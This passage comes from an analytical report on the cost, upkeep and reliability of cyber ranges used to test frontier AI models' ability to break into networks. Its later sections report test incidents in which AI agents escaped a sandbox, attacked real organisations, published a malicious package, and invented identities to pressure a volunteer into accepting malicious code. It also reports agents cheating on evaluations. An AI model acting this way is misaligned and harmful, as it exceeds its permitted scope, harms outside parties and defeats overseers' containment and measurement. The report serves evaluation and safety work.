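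Two equally good models would differ by three or more solves in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the jump from three solves to six may not reflect a real difference in ability. Counting steps gives a finer measure. Much of The Last Ones' useful life came before any model finished it, because testers could see models getting further along the route. AISI's April chart of average steps covers nine models going back to GPT-4o.

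Zero Energy had no such period because it had no milestones, so a run that fell short of the objective scored nothing. The results went straight from no solves to a solve in every completed run. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian, according to Engadget.

### What testers can still learn from a solved range

Zero Energy showed a clear difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. That result stays useful because AISI can run a new model from another company on the same network and see whether it performs more like Sol or its successors.

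Success rates on the range no longer distinguish the two Astra models, since both solved it in every run. Twelve solves in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, and eleven in eleven with about 74%. The models still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. But a provider can cut its prices or serve a model faster without making it any better at breaking into networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run also took about a third of its median time, so a tester needs several runs per model before differences in speed mean much. The number of tokens per solve would be a steadier measure, though a model that needs fewer tokens may have a higher price per token.

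A range can also stay useful for testing weaker models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models (which anybody can download and run), did about as well on its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A range that the best closed models have just solved should therefore distinguish stronger open-weight models from weaker ones for roughly another six months. This matters for policy because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Zero Energy would be an obvious way to find out when they arrive.

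This second life is getting shorter too. AISI measured the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

Testing later checkpoints of a model gives a range a little more use. AISI wrote in May that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what the best systems can do, so a tester may want to assess a model two or three times before release. Each assessment counts towards N in the cost formula.

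### What upkeep consists of

Some upkeep is needed because time passes. A builder who uses free evaluation copies of Windows has to rebuild the machines about twice a year, which averages about $350 a month in the worked budget. Windows domain passwords also expire after 42 days by default, so users may be unable to log in to a network restored from a copy saved five months ago. The owner can switch off expiry, which makes the range somewhat less realistic, or wind back the clocks on every machine.

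Images, the saved copies from which testers create each fresh network, can also stop working. Building a container image often requires downloading software, so a build can fail years after its recipe was published if a download is no longer available. Jiang and colleagues lost 18 of their 257 public environments to faults of this kind. At that rate, about one in five chains of three environments would contain a broken one if the environments were picked at random and not checked.

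Patching is harder because updating a range and leaving it alone both have drawbacks. Zero Energy's Windows patches dated from before September 2026, according to Help Net Security, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in November. Microsoft publishes security fixes every month, so the network was at least two rounds behind by then. Leaving the machines unpatched keeps old and new scores comparable, but researchers keep publishing flaws in the old software, and newer models may have been trained on those reports. Newer models may then score higher for reasons that have little to do with skill at intrusion.

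Updating a range may close the route that earlier models used. The builders of The Last Ones know its weaknesses and can leave them in place while patching the rest. At Zero Energy, the owner would have to work out from the logs of 23 successful runs what each model had relied on, and a patch might still remove a route that no model had found yet.

Mistakes in a range cost more to fix than ageing software does. In July 2026 AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. AISI does not think the prompt fully explains this, since some agents with correct instructions did the same, but it is adding checks that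 each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

The same incident shows one way runs can contaminate each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the network from a clean copy doesn't remove anything an agent has left on the internet.

AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. These changes are necessary, but they also alter the test. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and working without those tools is a different task.

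Upkeep also includes checking for shortcuts inside the network. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody has to read the logs to notice a shortcut, decide whether a real attacker could have used it, and, if not, redesign that part of the range. AI models could do some of this searching. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in their own cloud environment, which is much larger than a range.

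### The cost of rerunning older models

After any change that makes a range harder or easier, new scores cannot be compared with old ones until the owner reruns the older models on the changed range.

Suppose, for example, that after correcting Zero Energy's router, AISI repeats 12 runs for each of the three models it tested, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs last as long and cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run. Model usage would cost about $12,300. At the hourly rates in the worked budget, supervision and servers for about 1,200 hours would add $23,800, bringing the total to about $36,100. Testing all three models from both of the starting positions that AISI plans would double the total.

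One correction of this size every ten months would average $3,600 a month. After another $350 for expired evaluation copies, about $1,050 of the assumed $5,000 would be left for patches, security work and reading logs, which covers two and a half days of one person's time. The $5,000 is therefore probably too low for a range that AISI or a similar body uses on frontier models. If the range tested one model a month, raising the budget to $10,000 would add $5,000 to the cost of each assessment, however long the range lasted.

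Replacing a range requires similar work. To relate scores on the new range to scores on the old one, a tester has to run the same models on both. AISI's comparison in July took 122 runs, which would cost between $10,400 and $20,500 in model usage at $85 to $168 a run.

Owners can save some of the cost of reruns. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable, so a model that fails or succeeds every time need not use its full allotment of runs. Sometimes reruns are impossible, because companies withdraw old models and nobody outside can then test them. AISI's record on The Last Ones has gaps of this kind. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only runs of up to 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million.

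### What a short life does to the price

The table applies the cost formula to useful lives of one, six and 18 months. It covers the Windows range that four people build in five months and the quick Linux range that two people assemble from existing parts in one month. Upkeep stays at $5,000 a month and each assessment still takes 12 runs. For the Windows range, the endpoint protection fee varies with the range's useful life.

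| Useful life | Windows range, one model a month | Windows range, three models a month | Quick Linux range, one model a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $249,800 | $87,000 | $28,900 |
| 6 months | $51,400 | $20,900 | $13,500 |
| 18 months | $25,000 | $12,100 | $11,400 |

Extending the life of the expensive Windows range from one month to six saves about $198,000 per assessment, but another year after that saves only $26,000 more. The life of the cheap Linux range hardly matters because it costs little to build. Even if the owner rebuilt it every month, each assessment would cost only $28,900. The Windows range would have to last nearly 14 months to match that.

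An owner has to guess a range's useful life before paying for it. AISI predicted that its Zero Energy range would outlast 2026, but it didn't. The institute built the range after its April evaluation and took five months, so at most about four months of the year remained when it was ready. A builder who planned on 18 months of use and got only one month would pay ten times the expected price per assessment.

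A range can stay useful for longer if its owner wants to test open-weight models anyway. If the Windows range distinguished between the best closed models for one month and between open-weight models for another five, its useful life would be six months and each assessment would cost $51,400.

### Whether fast progress favours cheap ranges

These figures are the main argument for cheap ranges, because if nobody can predict how long a range will last, it makes sense to spend little on each one and replace it often. Progress has also been speeding up. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too.

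A doubling time gives a rough way to work out when extra labour is worth paying for. Suppose that doubling the labour on the Windows range makes it take a human expert twice as long, and that this keeps it ahead of the models for one more doubling time, 4.7 months. If the ordinary version would have lasted one month, the extra labour cuts the cost of each assessment from $249,800 to about $85,700. If it would have lasted six months, each assessment costs about $51,000 either way. If it would have lasted ten months, the extra labour raises the cost from $35,600 to $40,400.

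A short life doesn't by itself make a cheap design the better choice. When a range is close to what models can already do, making it harder pays off quickly. The extra labour pays off only if the range would otherwise last less than about 1.3 times the doubling time, so this threshold falls as progress speeds up. At a doubling time of two months, it would be about 2.6 months.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that extra labour extends a range's useful life by a predictable amount. AISI had only two ranges in May, so it doesn't use them to estimate time horizons. Expert hours are also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. Only a little over a third of the tasks behind AISI's trend have measured human times, and the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate.

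Defenders of hard ranges reply that a cheap test is of little use if every strong model passes it. AISI's single cyber tasks became this easy in the spring. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens, so adding more tasks of the same length would only have produced more perfect scores. In April AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy as well. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They think relevant tests will probably need people actively defending the network, because simpler settings are now too easy for models, and they warn that such tests are "significantly more complex and expensive to construct".

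Human defenders would also create a new kind of upkeep because, as Sperisen and colleagues note, the result depends on the defenders' skill. A model's result against a tired analyst in March wouldn't be comparable to its result against an expert in June. An owner could instead use the same version of an AI defender for years, but it would fall behind the attackers.

Some evidence suggests that fresh material can make a test useful again without making it more elaborate. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that Astra scored 39% on OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench after saturating the original. The rebuild presumably took a modest amount of work. But nobody has separated how much of the drop came from removing answers the model had already seen and how much came from harder problems. ExploitBench also tests single vulnerabilities, and fresh ones are much easier to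 collect than fresh corporate networks.

Models had not fully solved open ranges by mid-2026 either. In June the models in *AgentCyberRange* still missed hidden entry points, varied a lot between runs and struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in. These results predate both Astra models, so they are weak evidence of how models would do on the same ranges now.

A range seems more useful when its challenges vary in difficulty than when they are all easy or all hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the two models that Zero Energy separated so sharply. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware, success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy tier, from 15% to 30% on the medium tier and from 17% to 39% on the hard tier. Neither model solved a challenge in the elite tier. On CyScenarioBench, which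 is closer to an end-to-end assessment, average success rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular could therefore measure how much better Astra was and still had room to measure the next model. The tiers aren't perfect, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

The evidence favours hard ranges for testers who need to know whether the newest model has crossed a threshold, and the cheap approach for those who follow older or open-weight models. A tester who has already paid for a hard range could also make it harder. In May AISI said it was working on improvements to its existing ranges, including active defences. Obvious improvements to Zero Energy include closing the router hole and moving the range to servers that can run Credential Guard. If four people could do this in a month, the labour would cost $36,700, and rerunning the three older models would bring the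 total to about $73,000. That is 29% of the cost of building the Windows range, so the hardened version would need to last only about a third as long as a new one to be worth the money.

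## How cost limits the number and variety of ranges

Whether cheap ranges can replace costly ones depends partly on what each kind leaves out. The table lists multi-host ranges that their builders have described publicly since the start of 2025. It omits ranges in vendors' catalogues and in system cards, the safety documents that AI developers publish with new models.

| Range set | Builder | Distinct networks | Platform | Windows | Defences | Publicly available | Stated build effort |
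|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | AISI with SpecterOps | 2 | Virtual machines | AISI chose the platform partly to run it | None | No | None found |
| Zero Energy | AISI with SpecterOps | 1 | Virtual machines | Three Active Directory forests | Automated endpoint protection, nobody responding | No | Five months |
| *AgentCyberRange* | Fudan University | 8 | Containers | No Windows domains | Antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender in some | Yes | Six senior experts, time not stated |
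| CAIBench's range set | Alias Robotics | 12 | Containers | Active Directory appears in a sample diagram | Monitoring and firewalls, mostly for the AI to manage | Paying subscribers only | None found |
| RangeBench | Peking University, Huawei, Southeast University | 287 attack chains on 5 layouts | Containers | No | None described | Attack material for research use only | About 497 machine-hours, person-hours not recorded |

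Jiang and colleagues made the RangeBench benchmark from their generated ranges. The CAIBench row comes from Alias Robotics' *Cyber Range Benchmarks*, which lists 12 ranges with 16 challenges, two more of each than the earlier paper. In most of the tasks the AI defends, for example by investigating an outbreak or tuning a firewall, so the set hardly counts as an end-to-end assessment. On the same page, the company advertises its own model as excelling at these ranges, a claim outsiders can check only by buying a subscription.

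Another set, *Incalmo* (2025), has ten environments of 25 to 50 hosts each, based on reports of real attacks and earlier academic work, according to the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). PACEbench has five tasks in which the agent must break into an outer machine to reach the ones behind it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes the cost of building and maintaining multi-host networks as relatively high but gives no figures. The only build time in the table is five months, for Zero Energy.

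Containers, Linux and known vulnerabilities are common because builders can get them free and copy them easily. Windows networks, industrial control systems, cloud identity services, active defenders and simulated users are much rarer.

### Why the rare features are rare

Licence costs explain little of the shortage of Windows in cyber ranges. Even at the full Datacenter price, licences made up about 11% of the build cost of the four-person Windows range in the worked budget. Labour explains more, since somebody has to design the accounts and permissions for each network. Builders of open benchmarks also start from public collections of vulnerable containers, and they have no comparable source of Windows weaknesses.

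One exception is GOAD, a free practice lab for attacks on Active Directory. Of the test environments that *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compares, it comes closest to a real company's Windows network, and using it would save a tester most of the design work. But people publish guides to GOAD, so a model may have been trained on the solutions. Avoiding that problem means building a new network, which is expensive.

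Industrial control systems are harder to copy than office networks because software can't clone a physical controller the way it clones a virtual machine. Builders can get the equipment for a single event. For the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence exercise, the SANS Institute (2026) built a working power generation system for 16 international teams to defend, and its announcement mentions physical PLCs, the small computers that control industrial machines. But an AI tester needs a fresh copy for every run, so 12 simultaneous runs would need 12 sets of equipment. Simulating the controllers avoids this, but somebody who understands both the machinery and its security has to write an accurate simulation.

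Cost doesn't seem to rule out industrial ranges entirely, since AISI built Cooling Tower and the UK paid £590,500 for scenarios on critical infrastructure. But a model can get stuck before it reaches the industrial part of a range, as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview did in Cooling Tower. Starting the agent inside the industrial network would avoid this at little cost.

Zero Energy, the Fudan ranges and RangeBench lack cloud identity services, which manage a company's accounts on the provider's own servers. Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that most organisations rely on such services, along with cloud-based security tools. Fifty accounts would cost only $300 a month, at an assumed $6 per user. But these services are hard to isolate because they normally run only on the provider's computers, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A builder would have to open a connection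 to a live commercial service, get the provider's permission to attack accounts there, and make sure that the agent attacked nothing else. Alternatively, the builder could write an imitation of the service, which would avoid the isolation problem but add labour costs.

Few ranges have active defenders, partly because human analysts are expensive. In the worked budget, one analyst cost nearly five times as much as the attacking model. *AgentCyberRange* describes a cheaper option, an AI agent that watches some of the networks and reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. The range's owner still has to keep that defender the same from one test to the next.

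Cost probably explains the lack of simulated users less than it explains other omissions. Yamin and Katt's exercise system generated background traffic years ago, and language models can write plausible emails and chat messages cheaply. Simulated users are also less necessary in AISI's ranges, because the attacker starts with access. Leaving them out still removes some attack routes, such as stealing a login from a machine while an employee is using it. It also makes the agent easier to detect, because every unusual event comes from it, though this matters only if someone is monitoring the network.

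### Eight hand-built ranges without Windows

*AgentCyberRange* is the best public example of what skilled people can build with containers. Six experts, each with more than five years' experience, built its eight ranges and a separate set of tests on 15 web applications. The time they spent isn't recorded. If all six had worked full time for three months at £1,000 a day, the labour would have cost £360,000. Even if they had spent all that time on the ranges, each range would have cost £45,000 in labour, less than a tenth of the £500,000 estimated for Zero Energy.

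Only 43 of the 156 machines belong to an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven network segments, and an agent must work out which machines are worth attacking. In some ranges, machines restart during the run, so an agent that hasn't secured a way back in loses its access. The whole experiment ran on one Linux server with 32 processor cores and 247 GB of memory, about half the memory of the physical server in the worked budget.

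The experimenters gave six models three attempts at each range, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt. The table shows the average share of targets each model compromised when given only the entry addresses, and when also given the network map and the specific weaknesses.

| Model | Entry addresses only | With map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 30.1% |
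| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The percentages fit a total of 41 scored targets, so GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 13 per attempt. It compromised 18 in at least one of its three attempts. The results leave out 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. AISI avoids such refusals by testing models with their safeguards disabled, which most users of a public benchmark can't do.

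Agents often wasted effort on machines with no exploitable weakness and handled stored information badly. In one range, the route ran from the company's wiki to its code repository and then to a flaw in an internal application. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically for the repository login. PentestGPT-V2, a system designed for penetration testing, failed on the same cases. Ghanem had this kind of obstacle in mind when he argued for a coherent story across the network, and the Fudan experts created such an obstacle without Windows.

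The same ranges exposed agents to some defences. When antivirus software removed their files, agents altered the files and regained access, but they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The scorer counts the machines an agent has taken over, so triggering alerts lowers the score only if a defence then stops the agent. A range meant to measure stealth would need to score detection as well, and its designers would have to decide how many points to deduct for an alarm.

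Running the benchmark is cheap. GPT-5.5's attempts averaged 85 minutes, so three attempts at all eight ranges take about 34 hours. *AgentCyberRange* appears to list cost in millions of tokens. If so, each attempt used about 37 million tokens, and all 24 attempts would cost between $760 and $2,060 at the prices AISI's runs imply. That is no more than the cost of 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs at Zero Energy.

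### Many runs on one network

GPT-5.5's results varied widely across the eight ranges. In some, the best agents took over nearly everything, while in others they got no further than the entry point. A tester with only one of these ranges could have concluded that the model can take over almost any network or almost none, and more runs on the same range would not have corrected the mistake.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all networks of some kind and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average success rate of 50%. A tester who picks one network at random and does 12 runs will typically see about 11 successes or about one. Either result is a good measure of the model's reliability on that network but a poor estimate of its average across networks. A tester who does one run on each of 12 networks will usually see between four and eight successes, which is much closer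 to the average.

The general formula is:

variance of the score = B / G + V / (G × r)

B is the variance in success rates between networks, V is the average variance between runs on the same network, G is the number of networks, and r is the number of runs on each. In the example, B is 0.16 and V is 0.09. The typical error is the square root of the variance.

| Design | Total runs | Typical error |
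|---|---|---|
| 12 runs on one network | 12 | 41 percentage points |
| One run on each of 12 networks | 12 | 14 points |
| Three runs on each of eight networks, as in the Fudan experiment | 24 | 15 points |
| One run on each of 287 networks | 287 | 3 points |

Even 1,000 runs on one network would leave a typical error of 40 points, because more runs reduce only the second term. If all networks were equally hard, B would be zero and the first two designs would be equally good.

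The first two designs cost the same in model usage but different amounts to build. At the worked budget's $249,300 each, twelve Windows ranges would cost about $3 million and take four people five years to build one after another. Twelve quick Linux ranges, each of which two people could assemble in a month, would cost about $220,000 in labour, less than a single Windows range. Cost therefore pushes testers who insist on realism towards very few networks.

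Variants of one expensive range provide less information than the same number of independent ranges, because the variants share most of their weaknesses. If results on any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, 12 variants provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ranges, and no number of variants would provide more than two independent ranges would. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues count the 287 attack chains in their collection as independent, but not the 1,148 ranges.

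### What one solved range can establish

Zero Energy is an example of the 12-run design. The two Astra models solved it in all 23 completed runs, which is strong evidence that they can solve it reliably. But a model that could reliably break into only one in five networks hardened to the same standard would still have a 20% chance of solving the one AISI happened to build. Its chance of solving 12 independently built networks would be about four in a billion.

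In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly warns that the result isn't proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Testing on a single range can't show defenders how large that share is.

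Advocates of hand-built ranges can reply that AISI was asking whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened network, and one success on one suitable network is enough to show that. This fits the Jakarta Post's report that AISI treats its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The argument is weaker when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy might show that it lacks the skill in general, or that this network had few weaknesses it could find. Testers therefore need more networks to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous.

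### RangeBench's results

Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. Every range has three target machines in a row. In the easiest condition, the models received the network map, the vulnerable services, the relevant catalogue entries and any logins they needed, but no attack instructions.

| Model | Reached first target | Completed all three | Failed to finish after reaching the first |
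|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Jiang and colleagues call the failures in the last column a sustained-compromise gap. Kimi-K3 reached the first target in 73.8% of runs, the second in 87% of the runs that had reached the first, and the third in 87% of the runs that had reached the second. The other three models also did better on an average later step than on the first, so the gap doesn't show that joining steps together is harder for these models than carrying out a single step.

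Some of that is selection, since the model is more likely to be doing well in runs that get past the first machine. Even so, ordinary failures accumulating over three steps could produce most of the gap. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of harder later attacks from the effect of trouble keeping track of a long operation. To do that, they would have to start agents directly on the second or third machine and compare the results.

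Adding background machines was a cheap way to lengthen the test, but decoys alone can't turn a simple chain into a hard one. When the visible network grew from about seven machines to about 50, every model's success rate fell by around ten percentage points, while the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%.

The large number of chains doesn't remove uncertainty either. Jiang and colleagues put a deliberately conservative margin of error of eight percentage points on each model's success rate. The margin for the difference between two models is 16 points, which is larger than the gap between any two neighbours in the ranking. Repeating the runs would help show how much of the difference between models with similar success rates is luck.

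All 287 chains link three known vulnerabilities in Linux containers, so they are a large sample from a narrow population. Generating more networks reduces the error from having too few, but it doesn't make them more like the network of a company that runs Windows. The 55.7% result and its margin of a few points therefore apply only to containers.

### Whether cheap and costly ranges rank models alike

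A cheap range could replace a costly one if both ranked models in the same order and, for threshold tests, if a given score meant roughly the same on both. The best evidence would come from running the same models on the two ranges. The published results for *AgentCyberRange*, RangeBench and Zero Energy don't allow this comparison. *AgentCyberRange* and RangeBench have only DeepSeek-V4-Pro in common, and neither includes any of the three models that AISI ran on Zero Energy.

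On the Fudan ranges, OpenAI's model ranked ahead of DeepSeek's, followed by GLM and then Kimi. On RangeBench, the order of developers was exactly reversed. However, the two tests used different versions of some models. Kimi-K3 is newer than Kimi-2.6, GLM-5.2 is newer than GLM-5.1, and GPT-5.6-Luna is a different model from GPT-5.5. The reversal could come entirely from these differences, so it isn't evidence that the ranges would rank the same models differently.

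DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show that scores on one set of ranges don't carry over to another. When told the weaknesses, it compromised 16.2% of the Fudan targets. In RangeBench's easiest condition, it got an average of 46.2% of the way along each chain, despite being allowed fewer turns and less time. The Fudan ranges are probably harder for it, partly because their routes depend on information hidden in other machines. RangeBench also kept only the ranges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with instructions, which may have made the whole collection easier. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model still ranked below two others, which suggests that this filter didn't give it a large advantage over them.

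Experts designed one set of ranges and software assembled the other, but results from both indicate that finding the right weakness is a bigger obstacle for agents than knowing the network layout. On the Fudan ranges, giving agents the network map didn't raise the share of targets solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the six models. Naming the weaknesses as well raised it by about 13 percentage points. On RangeBench, the map alone raised Kimi-K3's success rate from 15.4% to 20.1%, and adding the services, weaknesses and logins raised it to 55.7%. A developer might learn where its agent gets stuck from either set.

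There is also weak evidence that models rank in the same order on the Fudan ranges as on AISI's. GPT-5.5 solved AISI's The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. On the Fudan ranges, GPT-5.5 finished well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. However, the order of a single pair of models would match by chance half the time, and the Opus versions differ.

The size of the gap between two models may matter more than their ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The first result looks like steady improvement, while the second looks like an ability that the earlier model lacked. Cheap ranges may show which model is stronger but miss the point at which a model can breach a hardened network.

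A proper comparison would cost little next to building a range. At the worked budget's rates, 12 runs on the Windows range cost about $5,650 per model. The 24 Fudan runs would cost up to about $2,700 with supervision, and one run on each of 40 RangeBench chains about $840, if the runs last as long as Kimi-K3's and use $10 of model time an hour. The total is roughly $9,200 per model, or $55,000 for six models, which is less than a quarter of the Windows range's build cost. Six models would come out in exactly the same order on two kinds of range by chance only one time in 720. Getting access to all the ranges would be harder than covering the cost, because AISI keeps the hand-built Windows ranges private and would have to run the comparison itself or let another tester use them.

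## Who runs end-to-end assessments, and whether cost is the reason

An organisation that could pay for such a comparison would still need AISI's permission to use its ranges and, for the newest models, the developers' permission. Few organisations have both. The table lists organisations that published results from multi-host ranges in 2025 and 2026, and where each got its ranges and models.

| Assessor | Kind of body | Range builder | Models |
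|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government institute | AISI with SpecterOps | Anthropic's and OpenAI's, some before release and with safeguards off |
| OpenAI | AI developer | OpenAI | Its own |
| Irregular | Contracted firm | Irregular | OpenAI's, by arrangement with OpenAI |
| Fudan University | University | Fudan University | Released models from several companies |
| Peking University, Huawei, Southeast University | Universities and a company | Their own software, from public parts | Released models from several companies |
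| Carnegie Mellon University (Incalmo) | University | Carnegie Mellon University | Released models from several companies |

OpenAI is in the table because its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included tests on small emulated networks. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, its first public evidence covered only attacks on single targets (a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system). Public evidence that the model could take over a hardened network came from AISI three months later.

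For *Synthetic APTs* (2026), another group rented or borrowed two exercises from a commercial platform called CYBER RANGES and ran AI attackers on them. One imitates a technology company, with about 20 hosts in seven network segments, including an Active Directory zone. In an earlier test, a single AI attacker took over this network in one session when nobody defended it. The other models two critical infrastructure organisations. It took several sessions, most of which ended in partial compromise.

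Seven separate builders made the ranges behind these results, but far fewer make the expensive ones. Only AISI has published results from a hardened Windows network, and SpecterOps helped build all three of AISI's published ranges.

Testing of unreleased models is even more concentrated. Apart from the developers, only AISI and Irregular have published end-to-end results that depended on special access. Irregular alone has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. CAISI, the US institute, also works closely with developers. Anthropic thanks AISI and CAISI for testing its safeguards, but those tests don't show whether a model can take over a network. Other firms may do similar work under confidentiality agreements without publishing, so the true number of testers is probably somewhat higher.

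### Barriers other than price

Developers decide who may test a model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its released models have classifiers that block tasks such as writing malware, and only cyber evaluators and some early-access partners get versions with weaker safeguards. AISI gets such versions because developers treat it as a trusted partner.

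Anyone else who tests a recent closed model partly measures its safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A university could therefore record a lower score for a new model even if that model is better at breaking into networks.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because a tester can run them without permission. But they lag closed models by four to six months, according to AISI work that Peter Haigh cites in an NCSC post quoted by Help Net Security. A tester who relies on them can therefore only confirm a danger that closed models already posed.

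Testers who do get access have little time. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a round of testing usually involves thousands of simulations and has a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. At Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so one copy of the network could finish only one run of that length in 72 hours. Finishing 12 in that time would take 12 copies, which would need four of the servers in the worked budget. The Windows licences alone for those servers would cost $108,800. A rich newcomer could pay that, but it could not build the range in three days, so it would have to commission one before any developer had promised it access to a model.

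Skilled staff are scarce as well. AISI spent less than £1,000 on model usage during a two-week search for mistakes in its own cloud platform, and one model found a five-step attack for under £150. Sorting the results took much more effort. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because separating serious flaws from deliberate design choices required the most experienced engineers. If four people had worked on the exercise full time at £1,000 a day each, their labour would have cost £40,000, at least 40 times the model bill.

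Organizations with enough money can hire some of these people, as the UK has through its contracts with Hack The Box and Grey Swan, but they can't buy access to a private range if its owner won't share it. AISI has good reasons to keep its ranges private.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Legal risk became much more visible in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

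Irregular ran the tests in most of these cases. In one scenario, the model's task was to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. They had also left internet access open by mistake, although the instructions stated that the models had none. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, took login credentials and got into its database.

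Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI (2026) described its own on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident in the same week. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and regards all four companies' disclosures as one issue.

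That description fits the cause better than the damage, since the models reached several organisations. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had been affected. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company's later account still gave no total.

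These incidents were rare and hard to spot. Anthropic found its three cases, about one run in 47,000, by reviewing more than 141,000 runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, and said his firm had fixed the fault within a day.

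AISI's July incident had a different cause, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of that model's 43 runs, and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it.

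That month, OpenAI's own testing failed in a third way, when its agents broke out of a closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Nearly everyone involved then stopped some work. AISI ended the related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Irregular paused the affected tests and, according to Semafor, cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports.

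Anthropic also suspended external cyber evaluations of all its unreleased models, and had restarted them by 31 August. So a fault at one contractor interrupted the work of other testers, who could not have paid to regain access during the suspension.

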